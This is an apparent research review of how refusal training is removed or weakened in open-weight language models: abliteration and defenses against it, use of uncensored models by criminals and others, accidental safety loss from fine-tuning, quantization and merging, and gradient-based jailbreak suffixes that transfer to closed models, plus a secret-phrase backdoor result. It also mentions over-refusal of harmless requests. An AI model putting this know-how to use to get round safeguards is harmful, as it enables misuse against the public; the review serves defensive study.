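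Deleting the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals of every kind. Both sides of the dispute may therefore be right, since refusal has a complicated structure inside the model but a simple edit can still disable the part that matters for misuse. The structure matters more to defenders, because protecting one direction can leave a model open to an attack on another.

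### Defenses against abliteration

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews results from several groups that trained models to keep refusing after someone deletes the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues (2025) simulated the deletion during training and taught the model to refuse anyway, which cut the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Abu Shairah and colleagues (2025) trained models to give longer refusals, so that the refusal signal spreads over many tokens. Abliteration then reduced refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in unprotected models.

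Other defenses are designed to mislead the attacker. Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted decoy directions that spoil the averaging step, which cut the success rate of one automated attack on a Llama model from 88.7% to 18%. Russinovich (2026) assumes the refusals will be removed and trains the model so that it then gives false answers to most hazardous requests.

Most of these results concern attacks that estimate a direction and delete it. An attacker can switch methods after seeing the defense, but the developer cannot revise weights that people have already downloaded. Kuo and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in defenses designed to resist fine-tuning. A simple form of abliteration still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, counting the best of 96 attempts, compared with 99% with no defense. Training also doesn't always spread refusal out as intended. In one model with seven billion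 parameters, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that safety training against attacks moved the refusal signal to an earlier layer, where it still occupied only a few dimensions.

### Are newer models harder to alter?

The developer of a newer removal method claims that deleting a direction works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. If so, model developers might be making refusal training harder to remove without having published how. Young tested the claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family.

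He altered every model with three or four methods that delete directions, and with the newer method, which adjusts the weights until the model's activity on harmful requests resembles its activity on harmless ones, without looking for a direction. He gave every method the same nominal search effort and the same limit on how much it could change the model's first-word predictions. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each altered model still refused. The figures below are the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

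| Older and newer release | Before any edit | After deleting directions (average) | After the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Refusal training was not uniformly harder to remove from the newer models. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best, since the newer model resisted the deletion of directions but not the newer method. In the larger Qwen pair, the newer method lost more of its effectiveness than the deletion of directions did. The two Mistral models refused almost equally often after the edit, although the newer one had refused far more before it.

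Much of the variation could be chance, because Young ran each method only once on the larger models. When he repeated the runs on the small Qwen pair, refusal rates moved by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point increase in the table disappeared. If the larger models vary as much between runs, only the OLMo increase after deleting directions clearly exceeds the noise under both of his noise models, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 52 points under one of them. The newer Gemma's small increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had put together himself, and it reversed on the public test sets.

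Even the OLMo result does not prove that better safety training was responsible, because the two releases differ in other ways. One possible cause is more varied wording at the start of refusals, which made deletion less effective in a separate study of a much smaller OLMo model, but Young did not measure this variation. He also relied on automatic judges, and no human checked their verdicts on altered models.

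A single failed attack is weak evidence of how well a model resists. Deleting the averaged direction did not help with Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of the harmful requests before and 90.1% after, but the newer method cut its refusal rate to 0.6%. Altered versions that other people had already published also sometimes removed refusals more effectively than Young's own. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests with little change in ability, compared with 14% for his best attempt. His refusal rates are therefore upper limits on what would remain after a more determined person's attack.

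### What removal does not do

Abliteration adds no knowledge, because the model learns from no new text, so an altered model may agree to a task that it can't do. Counting the refusals that disappear therefore overstates how much harmful help a person gains. Young cites an experiment by David and Gervais (2026) in which deleting a direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Carleo and colleagues (2026) found that altered programming models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but how well they did so depended on the model's size. In Young's tests on the larger models, a second classifier rated about three-quarters of the replies that weren't refusals as harmful.

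Removing refusal training can also make a model worse. Across the 42 altered models in Young's main comparison, the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Differences of a point or two could be random variation. But a stronger version of one edit lowered Gemma-4-31B's average score by 21.4 points and its score on one programming test by 53 points. Standard tests can miss subtler changes. Fafuła (2026) found that altered models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had never triggered refusals.

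Removing refusal training has a side effect that is useful to people with no harmful purpose: it can reduce mistaken refusals. Models sometimes refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous, and these refusals became significantly less common in 41 of Young's 42 altered models.

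## How widely are models with refusals removed used?

Nobody knows how many people use models with refusals removed, because the models can run on private computers that send no records to anyone. Researchers instead count listings and downloads on public sites, and look for services and forum posts that mention such models. This evidence shows that the models are easy to find and that some criminals use them, but it doesn't show what most users want.

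### Listings and downloads

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News). Each listing contains the files for one version of a model. Volunteers often publish compressed copies of a popular model at several levels of precision, so one altered model can account for many listings.

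*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a newer count that separates copies from originals. Its researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything that 15 prolific publishers had posted. A language model classified 12,360 of the 17,727 results as related to removing safeguards. Only 3,471 of these were original altered models, and the rest were 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges (models made by combining the weights of others) and 178 datasets. The total also includes models altered by fine-tuning, so it does not mean that the number of abliterated models doubled after May.

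*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), an older and even broader count, identified 11,598 "uncensored" text models on Hugging Face as of July 2025. The researchers inferred most models' status from their descriptions and from the models and datasets used to make them. About three-quarters were compressed copies, and they traced only 548 directly to abliteration. Their definition also covers models that never had safeguards, including the most popular entry, Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with 20 million downloads. The ten most popular entries account for nearly half of the downloads in the study, and several of the other nine are also base models.

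A better figure for altered models comes from Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a free program that automates abliteration. He told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total (reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over three billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open models between November 2023 and March 2026, and 13 million would be about 0.4% of that. The comparison is rough because Weidmann's program came out only in 2025 and people also alter models by other means. The 3,500 models would also be only about 0.2% of the roughly two million models of all kinds that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted on Hugging Face.

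Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. A server that fetches a new copy whenever it restarts adds a download each time, and a person who tries five versions adds five. But someone can copy a file to other machines without downloading it again, or serve thousands of customers from one copy. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on five other hosting platforms too, so Hugging Face's figures miss some of the distribution.

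### How easy it has become to get one

In May 2026 the Financial Times used Weidmann's program to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware, and the altered model then answered questions about the toxicity of ricin that the original had refused. The newspaper and the AI security company Alice also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which answered a question about dispersing chlorine gas indoors, wrote code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

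The newspaper's article gives examples rather than success rates, but Alice, a company that sells protection against AI misuse, had published rates a month earlier. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes how Alice used the same program on six models and gave each 110 dangerous prompts, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons. The altered models complied with 96% to 100% of the prompts. These figures measure how often the models complied, which is easier to test than whether their answers would work.

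Altered models that people download may refuse more often than this. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to 12 abliterated models from Hugging Face, and 68% of the replies contained no refusal phrase, compared with 12.5% for the original models. These models were older, and the prompts and scoring also differed. Orr also concludes that strong safety training gives no protection, because Nvidia's Nemotron went from refusing every prompt to answering every one. Young's results varied more. Gemma-4-31B kept refusing after one kind of edit but almost never refused after another.

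Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, runs altered models for its customers, so they can use the largest ones without data-center hardware. At the end of August 2026, it launched a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that lacks many of the usual safeguards and advertised it for "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing", according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Customers use it through a web page or an API. The company says on its site, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, that software written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models needs only a new address and key to work with the altered one.

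Abliteration.ai told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and its business customers can set their own rules for what the model may answer. But the site advertises that it retains no data by default, which makes it hard to spot a harmful project spread over many sessions. The company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

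The original GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive hacking tasks, so customers who want help with cyberattacks may gain little from the removal of its refusals and may benefit more from having the model hosted for them. Removing them could make more difference on subjects where the original does refuse.

### Evidence of criminal use

Lin and colleagues examined 188 web applications that seemed to offer uncensored text generation and identified the models behind 65 of them. Fifty-two of these applications used at least one uncensored model. Of those, 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers class both as malicious services, but erotic role-play between an adult and a chatbot is not in itself a crime, so not all 52 are criminal businesses.

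One role-play service, with more than 14,000 active users, reportedly offered scenarios involving child sexual abuse. The service had rules against these scenarios and had begun to remove them, but users disguised new ones. It ran on two uncensored open-weight models, which it had renamed so that customers wouldn't recognize them. Lin and colleagues studied only models that generate text, so their figures leave out altered image generators, which can also be used to make child abuse material.

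The researchers found 32 listings involving uncensored models on three underground forums. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the paid criminal chatbots. The number is small, but many readers can follow one set of instructions without leaving any further trace on the forum. Some of the advertised chatbots didn't depend on removing refusals. WormGPT, for example, was advertised as running on GPT-J-6B, an early base model.

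Other evidence comes from individual cases. WXXI News describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended Weidmann's program. Neither case shows that a model gave useful help. Such reports also cover only people who talked about what they were doing, so they can't show how common the practice is.

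### Legitimate demand

Many people want these models for harmless reasons. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub that ran on uncensored models, and judged only 14 to be designed for malicious services. Most of the 229 ran a model locally, for uses such as document processing and voice assistance. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* later counted 1,643 GitHub projects, but that total includes projects that only recommend an uncensored model.

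Security testers have the clearest professional case for using models with refusals removed. They need to write attack code to check whether a defense stops it, and a model trained to refuse requests for such code gets in their way. Hugging Face had this problem with closed models after the July 2026 break-in and turned to open-weight models, though these may not have had their refusals removed. Gizmodo reports that many customers complained when Claude Fable 5 refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. A co-founder of Abliteration.ai argues that defenders must be able to imitate attackers to keep up with them. According to SC Media, some security companies find models with refusals removed valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

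Altered models can also help build safeguards. Training a classifier requires examples of the text it should block, which ordinary models often refuse to write. Abliteration.ai sells its model for this purpose. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, suggests that police could use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks. His center has also used them to warn lawmakers, giving members of Congress a live demonstration in April 2026 of how people can exploit them (NCITE, 2026).

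Weidmann objects to the refusals themselves. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may discuss, which creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also thinks that if only the powerful could use unrestricted models, those models would entrench their power. His argument applies to people with no professional need for an altered model. They may well be the majority of users, but nobody has measured their share.

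### Could a search engine do the same?

Weidmann also compares AI models to search engines, which criminals use too. If an altered model only repeats what anyone can find online, removing its refusals does little extra harm. Tech Against Terrorism, a counterterrorism organization, tested this objection in a July 2026 pilot study.

The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Testers phrased each request with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a question from a researcher. They sent each prompt to each model once, with no jailbreak or follow-up. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. They complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those presented as research, although the technical content was the same.

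Two of the 27 were altered models that third parties had published for download. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%. These rates differ greatly from the overall result, but two models are too few to represent the thousands of altered versions in circulation.

For each prompt, the testers had software run equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time, then graded how much more the model had provided. About a third of the responses gave real help toward making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what the search had found. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond public information at least once, and nine of them produced accurate, usable instructions.

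This is evidence against the claim that models only repeat what a search would find. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of removing refusals, because only two models in the sample had been altered. At least 13 of the 15 that went beyond public information still had whatever safeguards their developers had given them. A model also counted among the 15 if it gave just one such answer, and a patient person might find more public information than the automated search did. Nobody tested whether people given the answers could carry out more of an attack than people given a search engine.

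The pilot has other limits. A real user could rephrase a refused request or try a jailbreak, so the unaltered models would probably give more help in practice than they did in the test. The testers covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse they had listed, so the overall rates could change once they test the rest. The organization's director also campaigns for developers to try removing their own models' refusals before release, and to hold back capable models whose safeguards fail. His advocacy is a reason to want an independent group to repeat the measurements, though it does not make them wrong.

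The comparison with search also leaves out encouragement. A search engine may return the same facts as an altered model, but it doesn't hold a conversation with the user. Hunter worries less about the information than about altered models that cheerfully praise a plan to build a bomb, especially when the user has few other people to talk to.

Skeptics reply that terrorists usually choose cheap, simple tools and that AI mostly saves them time. Small altered models are cheap and simple to run, but the largest are neither without a hosting service. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, but that total includes all kinds of AI tools. WXXI News reports that people have also planned mass violence using popular chatbots with their safeguards in place, so some of those plots may not have required an altered model.

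## Can ordinary modification weaken a model's safety by accident?

Yes, although the effect ranges from nothing measurable to an almost complete loss of refusals. Many people modify an open-weight model without intending to make it less safe. They train it on their own documents, compress it to fit on a laptop, or combine it with another model to add a skill. All of these alter the weights that hold the refusal training, and the modified model may answer harmful requests that the original refused.

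### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The founding result comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service, on three kinds of data. The first was openly harmful requests paired with answers the models should have refused to give. The second was ten conversations that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to present itself as completely obedient, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged them. The third was ordinary data for making models more helpful: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images.

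The safety test used 330 harmful instructions on 11 subjects that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the percentage of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 obedience examples | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
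| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0 → 18.8 |

The harmless data weakened safety much less than the other two kinds, but it did so in every case. After one pass through Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave fully harmful answers to about one instruction in six, up from almost none. Training more aggressively than Meta recommended generally weakened safety further, though extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than others, possibly because the original safety training covered those subjects less well.

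Nothing in Alpaca teaches a model to help with fraud, but a typical harmless dataset contains no refusals, so training on it makes the model more likely to begin responses helpfully in general. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its response. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a 2026 study of safety loss during fine-tuning, lists several other proposed causes, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights and that some harmless examples resemble the original safety training closely enough to override it.

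Fine-tuning can suppress a model's refusals while leaving its internal detection of harmful requests intact. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports this for three models that take speech and other sound as input. Jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time before fine-tuning and, in the worst case, 87% of the time after it. The 87% figure comes from harmless recordings that the researchers selected for their closeness to harmful content, so a company training on its own customer calls should expect a smaller increase. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that routes a harmful request to a refusal. If so, a model's refusals could be easy to restore as well as easy to lose.

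The broadest replication is *TamperBench* (2026), by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues. They tested 21 open-weight models, five with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering, two of which were fine-tuning on harmless data. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some of the models counted as harmful were barely usable. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on that test, for example, fell from 59% to 18%.

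All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one kind of tampering. Harmless fine-tuning was among the milder kinds, but it still made models more harmful with little loss of ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues picked the worst of 40 settings, so the 0.35 reflects an unlucky choice, and a typical user would probably do less damage. Most of the models had eight billion parameters or fewer. Two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter, but the researchers tested those only with harmful data.

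### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarser scale. Four bits can represent sixteen values. Suppose the weights in one small group lie between −0.8 and 0.7, so the sixteen values are −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7. A weight of 0.237 then becomes 0.2, an error of 0.037. With eight bits, the same range has 256 values about 0.006 apart, and the weight becomes roughly 0.235, an error of about 0.002.

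Each error is small, but nearly every weight has one, and the probability of the next word depends on billions of weights together. If a refusal and a compliant opening are almost equally probable, the errors can make either one more likely than the other.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models with up to about seven billion parameters at several levels of precision. Formats whose names begin with Q are common on home computers. AWQ and GPTQ run sample text through the model and choose the rounding that least changes its calculations on that text. A "hidden loss" in the table means the model's refusal rate fell by at least ten points while its measured quality fell by no more than two.

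| Format | Nominal bits | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) | Versions with a hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 | 1 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

(The changes in refusal rate come from an AI judge, and the hidden losses from a separate measure of refusal, so the last two columns do not match exactly.)

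The number of bits explains only part of this. Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all use about four bits per weight, but Q4_K_M hardly changed refusals, while AWQ and GPTQ sometimes removed most of them. The largest drops were in a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 62 percentage points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell by 16 points with AWQ and 12 with GPTQ.

Other audits disagree about which methods are safe, and even about whether quantization makes models refuse less or more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that an audit of 66 quantized versions by Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) found no method consistently safest. Kaya's own experiments suggest a reason for the disagreement. In a comparison of three models of three to four billion parameters with their four-bit copies, quantization changed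 the models in different ways.

The four-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45% for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. According to an AI judge, the original continued into harmful content 18% of the time and the four-bit copy 24.2%. Based on human labels, the increase was 19 percentage points, but with a wide margin of error (6 to 33). Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

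Kaya then altered the weights by the same amount as the real rounding had, but in a shuffled or random pattern. Some of these versions shifted by several points, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the direction of the change, and halving them gave Llama-3.2-3B about half the effect. So the outcome depends on the particular errors a method makes in a particular model, which would explain why a method that is harmless for one model can damage another. AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and Q4_K_M changed neither model, in line with Kadadekar's results.

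At eight bits, Kaya found no significant change in any model's rate of harmful answers, and Kadadekar found changes of less than three points. There is a similar threshold for rounding a model's working memory, the record it keeps of a conversation while it writes. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that the refusal rates of six models on 520 harmful requests stayed within one point of the original at eight bits and within two points at four. At two bits, Gemma 2 9B's rate fell from 99% to 8%. Individual answers can change even when the overall rate is stable. With four-bit memory, Mistral 7B complied with about 15% of the requests it had previously refused, but it also began to refuse nearly as many others.

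### Merging

Merging requires no further training. In its simplest form, the software averages each weight in model A with the corresponding weight in model B:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_B.$$

If a single number represented how strongly a model refuses, merging a model at 1 with a model at 0 would produce a model at 0.5. That may be enough for it to refuse the most blatant requests but not borderline ones.

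People who want to add a skill usually start from a safe base model and add part of the difference between a specialist model and that base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda(\theta_{\text{skill}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The difference between the specialist's weights and the base model's includes every change made by the specialist's training, including any loss of refusals. If the base has a refusal component of 1, the specialist has 0.4, and the difference is scaled by $\lambda = 0.5$ before being added to the base, the merged model has $1 + 0.5 \times (0.4 - 1) = 0.7$.

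*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on unsafe behavior along with expertise. Later work shows that the damage depends on the models involved. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) built 120 merges from three base models and tested each on 400 harmful requests. The merges added either a mathematics skill or a model whose refusals someone had already removed. Such a model can reach users without a label.

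Adding the mathematics model did not make Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B less safe. Both seemed to become safer, but most of that improvement came from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Adding the model without refusals raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 20% to as much as 61%, and Llama's from 17% to 54%. Mistral 7B's rate started at 48% and rose with either model added. The four merging methods gave nearly identical results, so users can't avoid the problem by switching between them.

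Real behavior also doesn't divide as neatly as the numbers in the toy example. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) comes closest to that example. It blended two chat models with their base models, and scores on a test of toxic text became less safe as the base model's share grew, until they settled near the base model's level. The paper argues that this creates no new danger, because the base model is already public. That is a fair point about the world's total risk, but it doesn't help a company that believes its merged model still has the chat model's safeguards.

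Merging models can also preserve one model's safety training while erasing most of the other's skill. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, averaged the weights of a model that refused 88% of jailbreak prompts with those of one that refused 0.8%, and the merged model refused 81%. Training the first model to refuse had changed its weights four to five times as much as the second model's training had, so the first model's changes dominated the average. The second model had been trained to grade how harmful medical requests are, and accuracy on that task fell from 77% to 12.7% after the merge. The experiment covered only one pair of models with a billion parameters each.

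### Why capability tests miss the damage

A company that has modified a model will usually test it on its intended job. Such tests contain few or no harmful requests, and the results on abliteration showed that a model can lose its refusals with little effect on its other abilities.

Kadadekar looked for a quality measure that could replace a safety test after quantization. For each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models. Four-bit Qwen2.5-7B kept its medical knowledge best, losing only 1.7%, but it was one of two models whose refusals of harmful medical requests declined substantially. However, the five original models differed from one another more than quantization changed any of them, so a hospital's choice of model would matter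 more than its choice of precision.

Even a sensitive measure of general damage can miss a change in how a model responds to jailbreaks. Kaya measured the probability each compressed model gave to the original's answers to harmless questions. With half the rounding error of actual compression, Llama-3.2-3B's probabilities had barely changed, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Microsoft and Nvidia warn businesses about the same problem in joint guidance, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

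### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to reduce the loss of safety from fine-tuning is to add examples of harmful requests being refused to the training data. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. When they added 250 refusal examples, the rate rose to only 21.8%, so the examples prevented less than half of the increase. Adding 1,000 examples was no better, with a rate of 22.1%. They did not measure whether the added refusals made the model less useful.

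A developer can also restrict what fine-tuning changes, as the penalty described earlier does for a reply's first few tokens. *RefusalGuard* (2026) protects the internal structure behind refusals while the rest of the model learns. Ordinary fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning with RefusalGuard preserved them much better, with mathematics scores that the researchers describe as competitive.

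Much the same arithmetic as merging can also restore refusals after training. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* describes a method that adds a "safety vector", a set of weight changes that restores refusals with little or no loss in performance. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, blend a specialized model's weight changes with those from safety training. An earlier version of the work reports large safety gains for models specialized in medicine and finance, with minimal or no loss on tests in those fields.

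Hammoud and colleagues treat safety as one more skill and choose mixing proportions that preserve it. This requires generating safety examples and repeating the optimization for every merge. Ma and colleagues avoid using data by subtracting from an added skill the part that lies along the model's refusal directions. This uses the same arithmetic as abliteration, but to preserve refusal rather than remove it, and it leaves the skill largely intact. However, it prevents only damage that resembles abliteration, and it can't strengthen a base model whose safety was already weak.

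In these studies, the safest choice for quantization is to keep more bits, which takes more memory. Kaya's eight-bit copies used 8.5 bits per weight, including the overhead for each group, and the four-bit copies used 4.5, so the safer copy was almost twice as large. Some researchers try to protect refusals during the rounding or repair them afterwards, but Kadadekar's audit did not include these methods. Kadadekar offers a lightweight screening test that checks whether a model's refusals still begin in their usual ways and have their usual length. The test flagged all ten of the most worrying versions (the nine hidden losses and one near miss) for full safety testing and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low risk. However, Kadadekar tuned the test on those same versions and says it needs recalibrating for use elsewhere.

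Whatever the modification, the most dependable check is to test the finished file against the original on the same harmful and harmless requests. The AI judge changed its verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts even for Kaya's eight-bit copies, which were no less safe overall. A tester therefore has to compare overall rates, ideally including an eight-bit copy to show how much change is noise. The AI judge also undercounted harm, which Kaya established by labeling 800 replies by hand. It found harm in 21% of one model's replies, where the human labels implied 38%.

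Retesting is meant to catch accidental damage, and it can miss deliberate sabotage. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of their test instructions, but to 63.3% when they added a secret phrase to the instructions.

### Who tests the copies

The developer of a closed model can test each compressed or updated version before serving it. If the developer sells fine-tuning, it can also apply these remedies to its customers' training runs. Hossain and colleagues point out that defenses applied during or after fine-tuning depend on this kind of central control.

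An open-weight developer can test the files it publishes, including any quantized versions it makes itself, but it never sees most of the versions other people make from them. Public sites host tens of thousands of merges, and Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification, in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a fault. For example, someone may be running a four-bit copy, made by a stranger, of a merge between two fine-tuned models on their laptop. The original developer's safety results do not cover that file, and the person who compressed it may have checked only that it still writes good code.

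## Does access to the weights make jailbreaks easier to find?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an unmodified model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Someone who has the weights can search for jailbreaks by calculation instead of guesswork, and can do it in private. But that person can also remove the refusals, which takes less effort, so jailbreaks matter mainly for models the attacker can't alter: copies of the open model that businesses serve to the public, and closed models that respond to the same inputs. Jailbreaks found on open models transferred well to several closed models in 2023, but transfer was much weaker in most tests on newer ones. Many successful jailbreaks also need no access to the weights.

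### From guessing to calculation

A gradient lists how fast a result changes as each of its inputs changes. If $f = 2a - 5b$, the gradient is $(2, -5)$. Raising $a$ slightly raises $f$ by twice that amount, and raising $b$ slightly lowers $f$ by five times that amount. Anyone who has the gradient can tell which way to move each input without testing them one at a time.

Training uses the gradient to decide how to adjust the weights. A jailbreak search keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to decide how to change the text. If $x$ is a harmful request, $s$ is extra text that the searcher may choose freely, and $y$ is the opening of a compliant answer, the aim is to find

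$$s^* = \arg\max_s \; p_\theta(y \mid x, s),$$

the extra text that makes the compliant opening most probable. The search can concentrate on the opening, where refusal training has most of its effect.

This kind of search requires white-box access, the ability to read a model's weights, internal activity and gradients as well as its answers. A chatbot user sees only a refusal, which looks the same whether the compliant answer had a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. Someone with the weights can measure that probability and see whether a change to the prompt has raised it. Blind guessing would be hopeless, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different texts of 20 tokens.

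Searching over text is also harder than the toy example, because a word can't be changed by a hundredth. The gradient can only indicate which replacements look promising, and the software then has to test them. By the figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the best-known method runs about 256,000 such tests to find 20 tokens. On a provider's service, each test would be a request tied to an account, but someone with the weights can run the tests on their own machine, where the provider can't count them.

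### The results of 2023

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for finding a single suffix, a string added after the request, that would work on many different requests. They optimized the suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% with the open model Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

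The Llama result is more impressive because Vicuna barely refused to begin with. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) later tested both models with plain harmful requests, sending each request up to 15 times. Vicuna complied at least once with 83% of the requests, and a Llama 2 model with 7%.

Zou and colleagues then tried suffixes found on open models against closed models, using 388 harmful requests. In the last column of the table, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked on it.

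| Closed model | No attack | Best single suffix found on Vicuna | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
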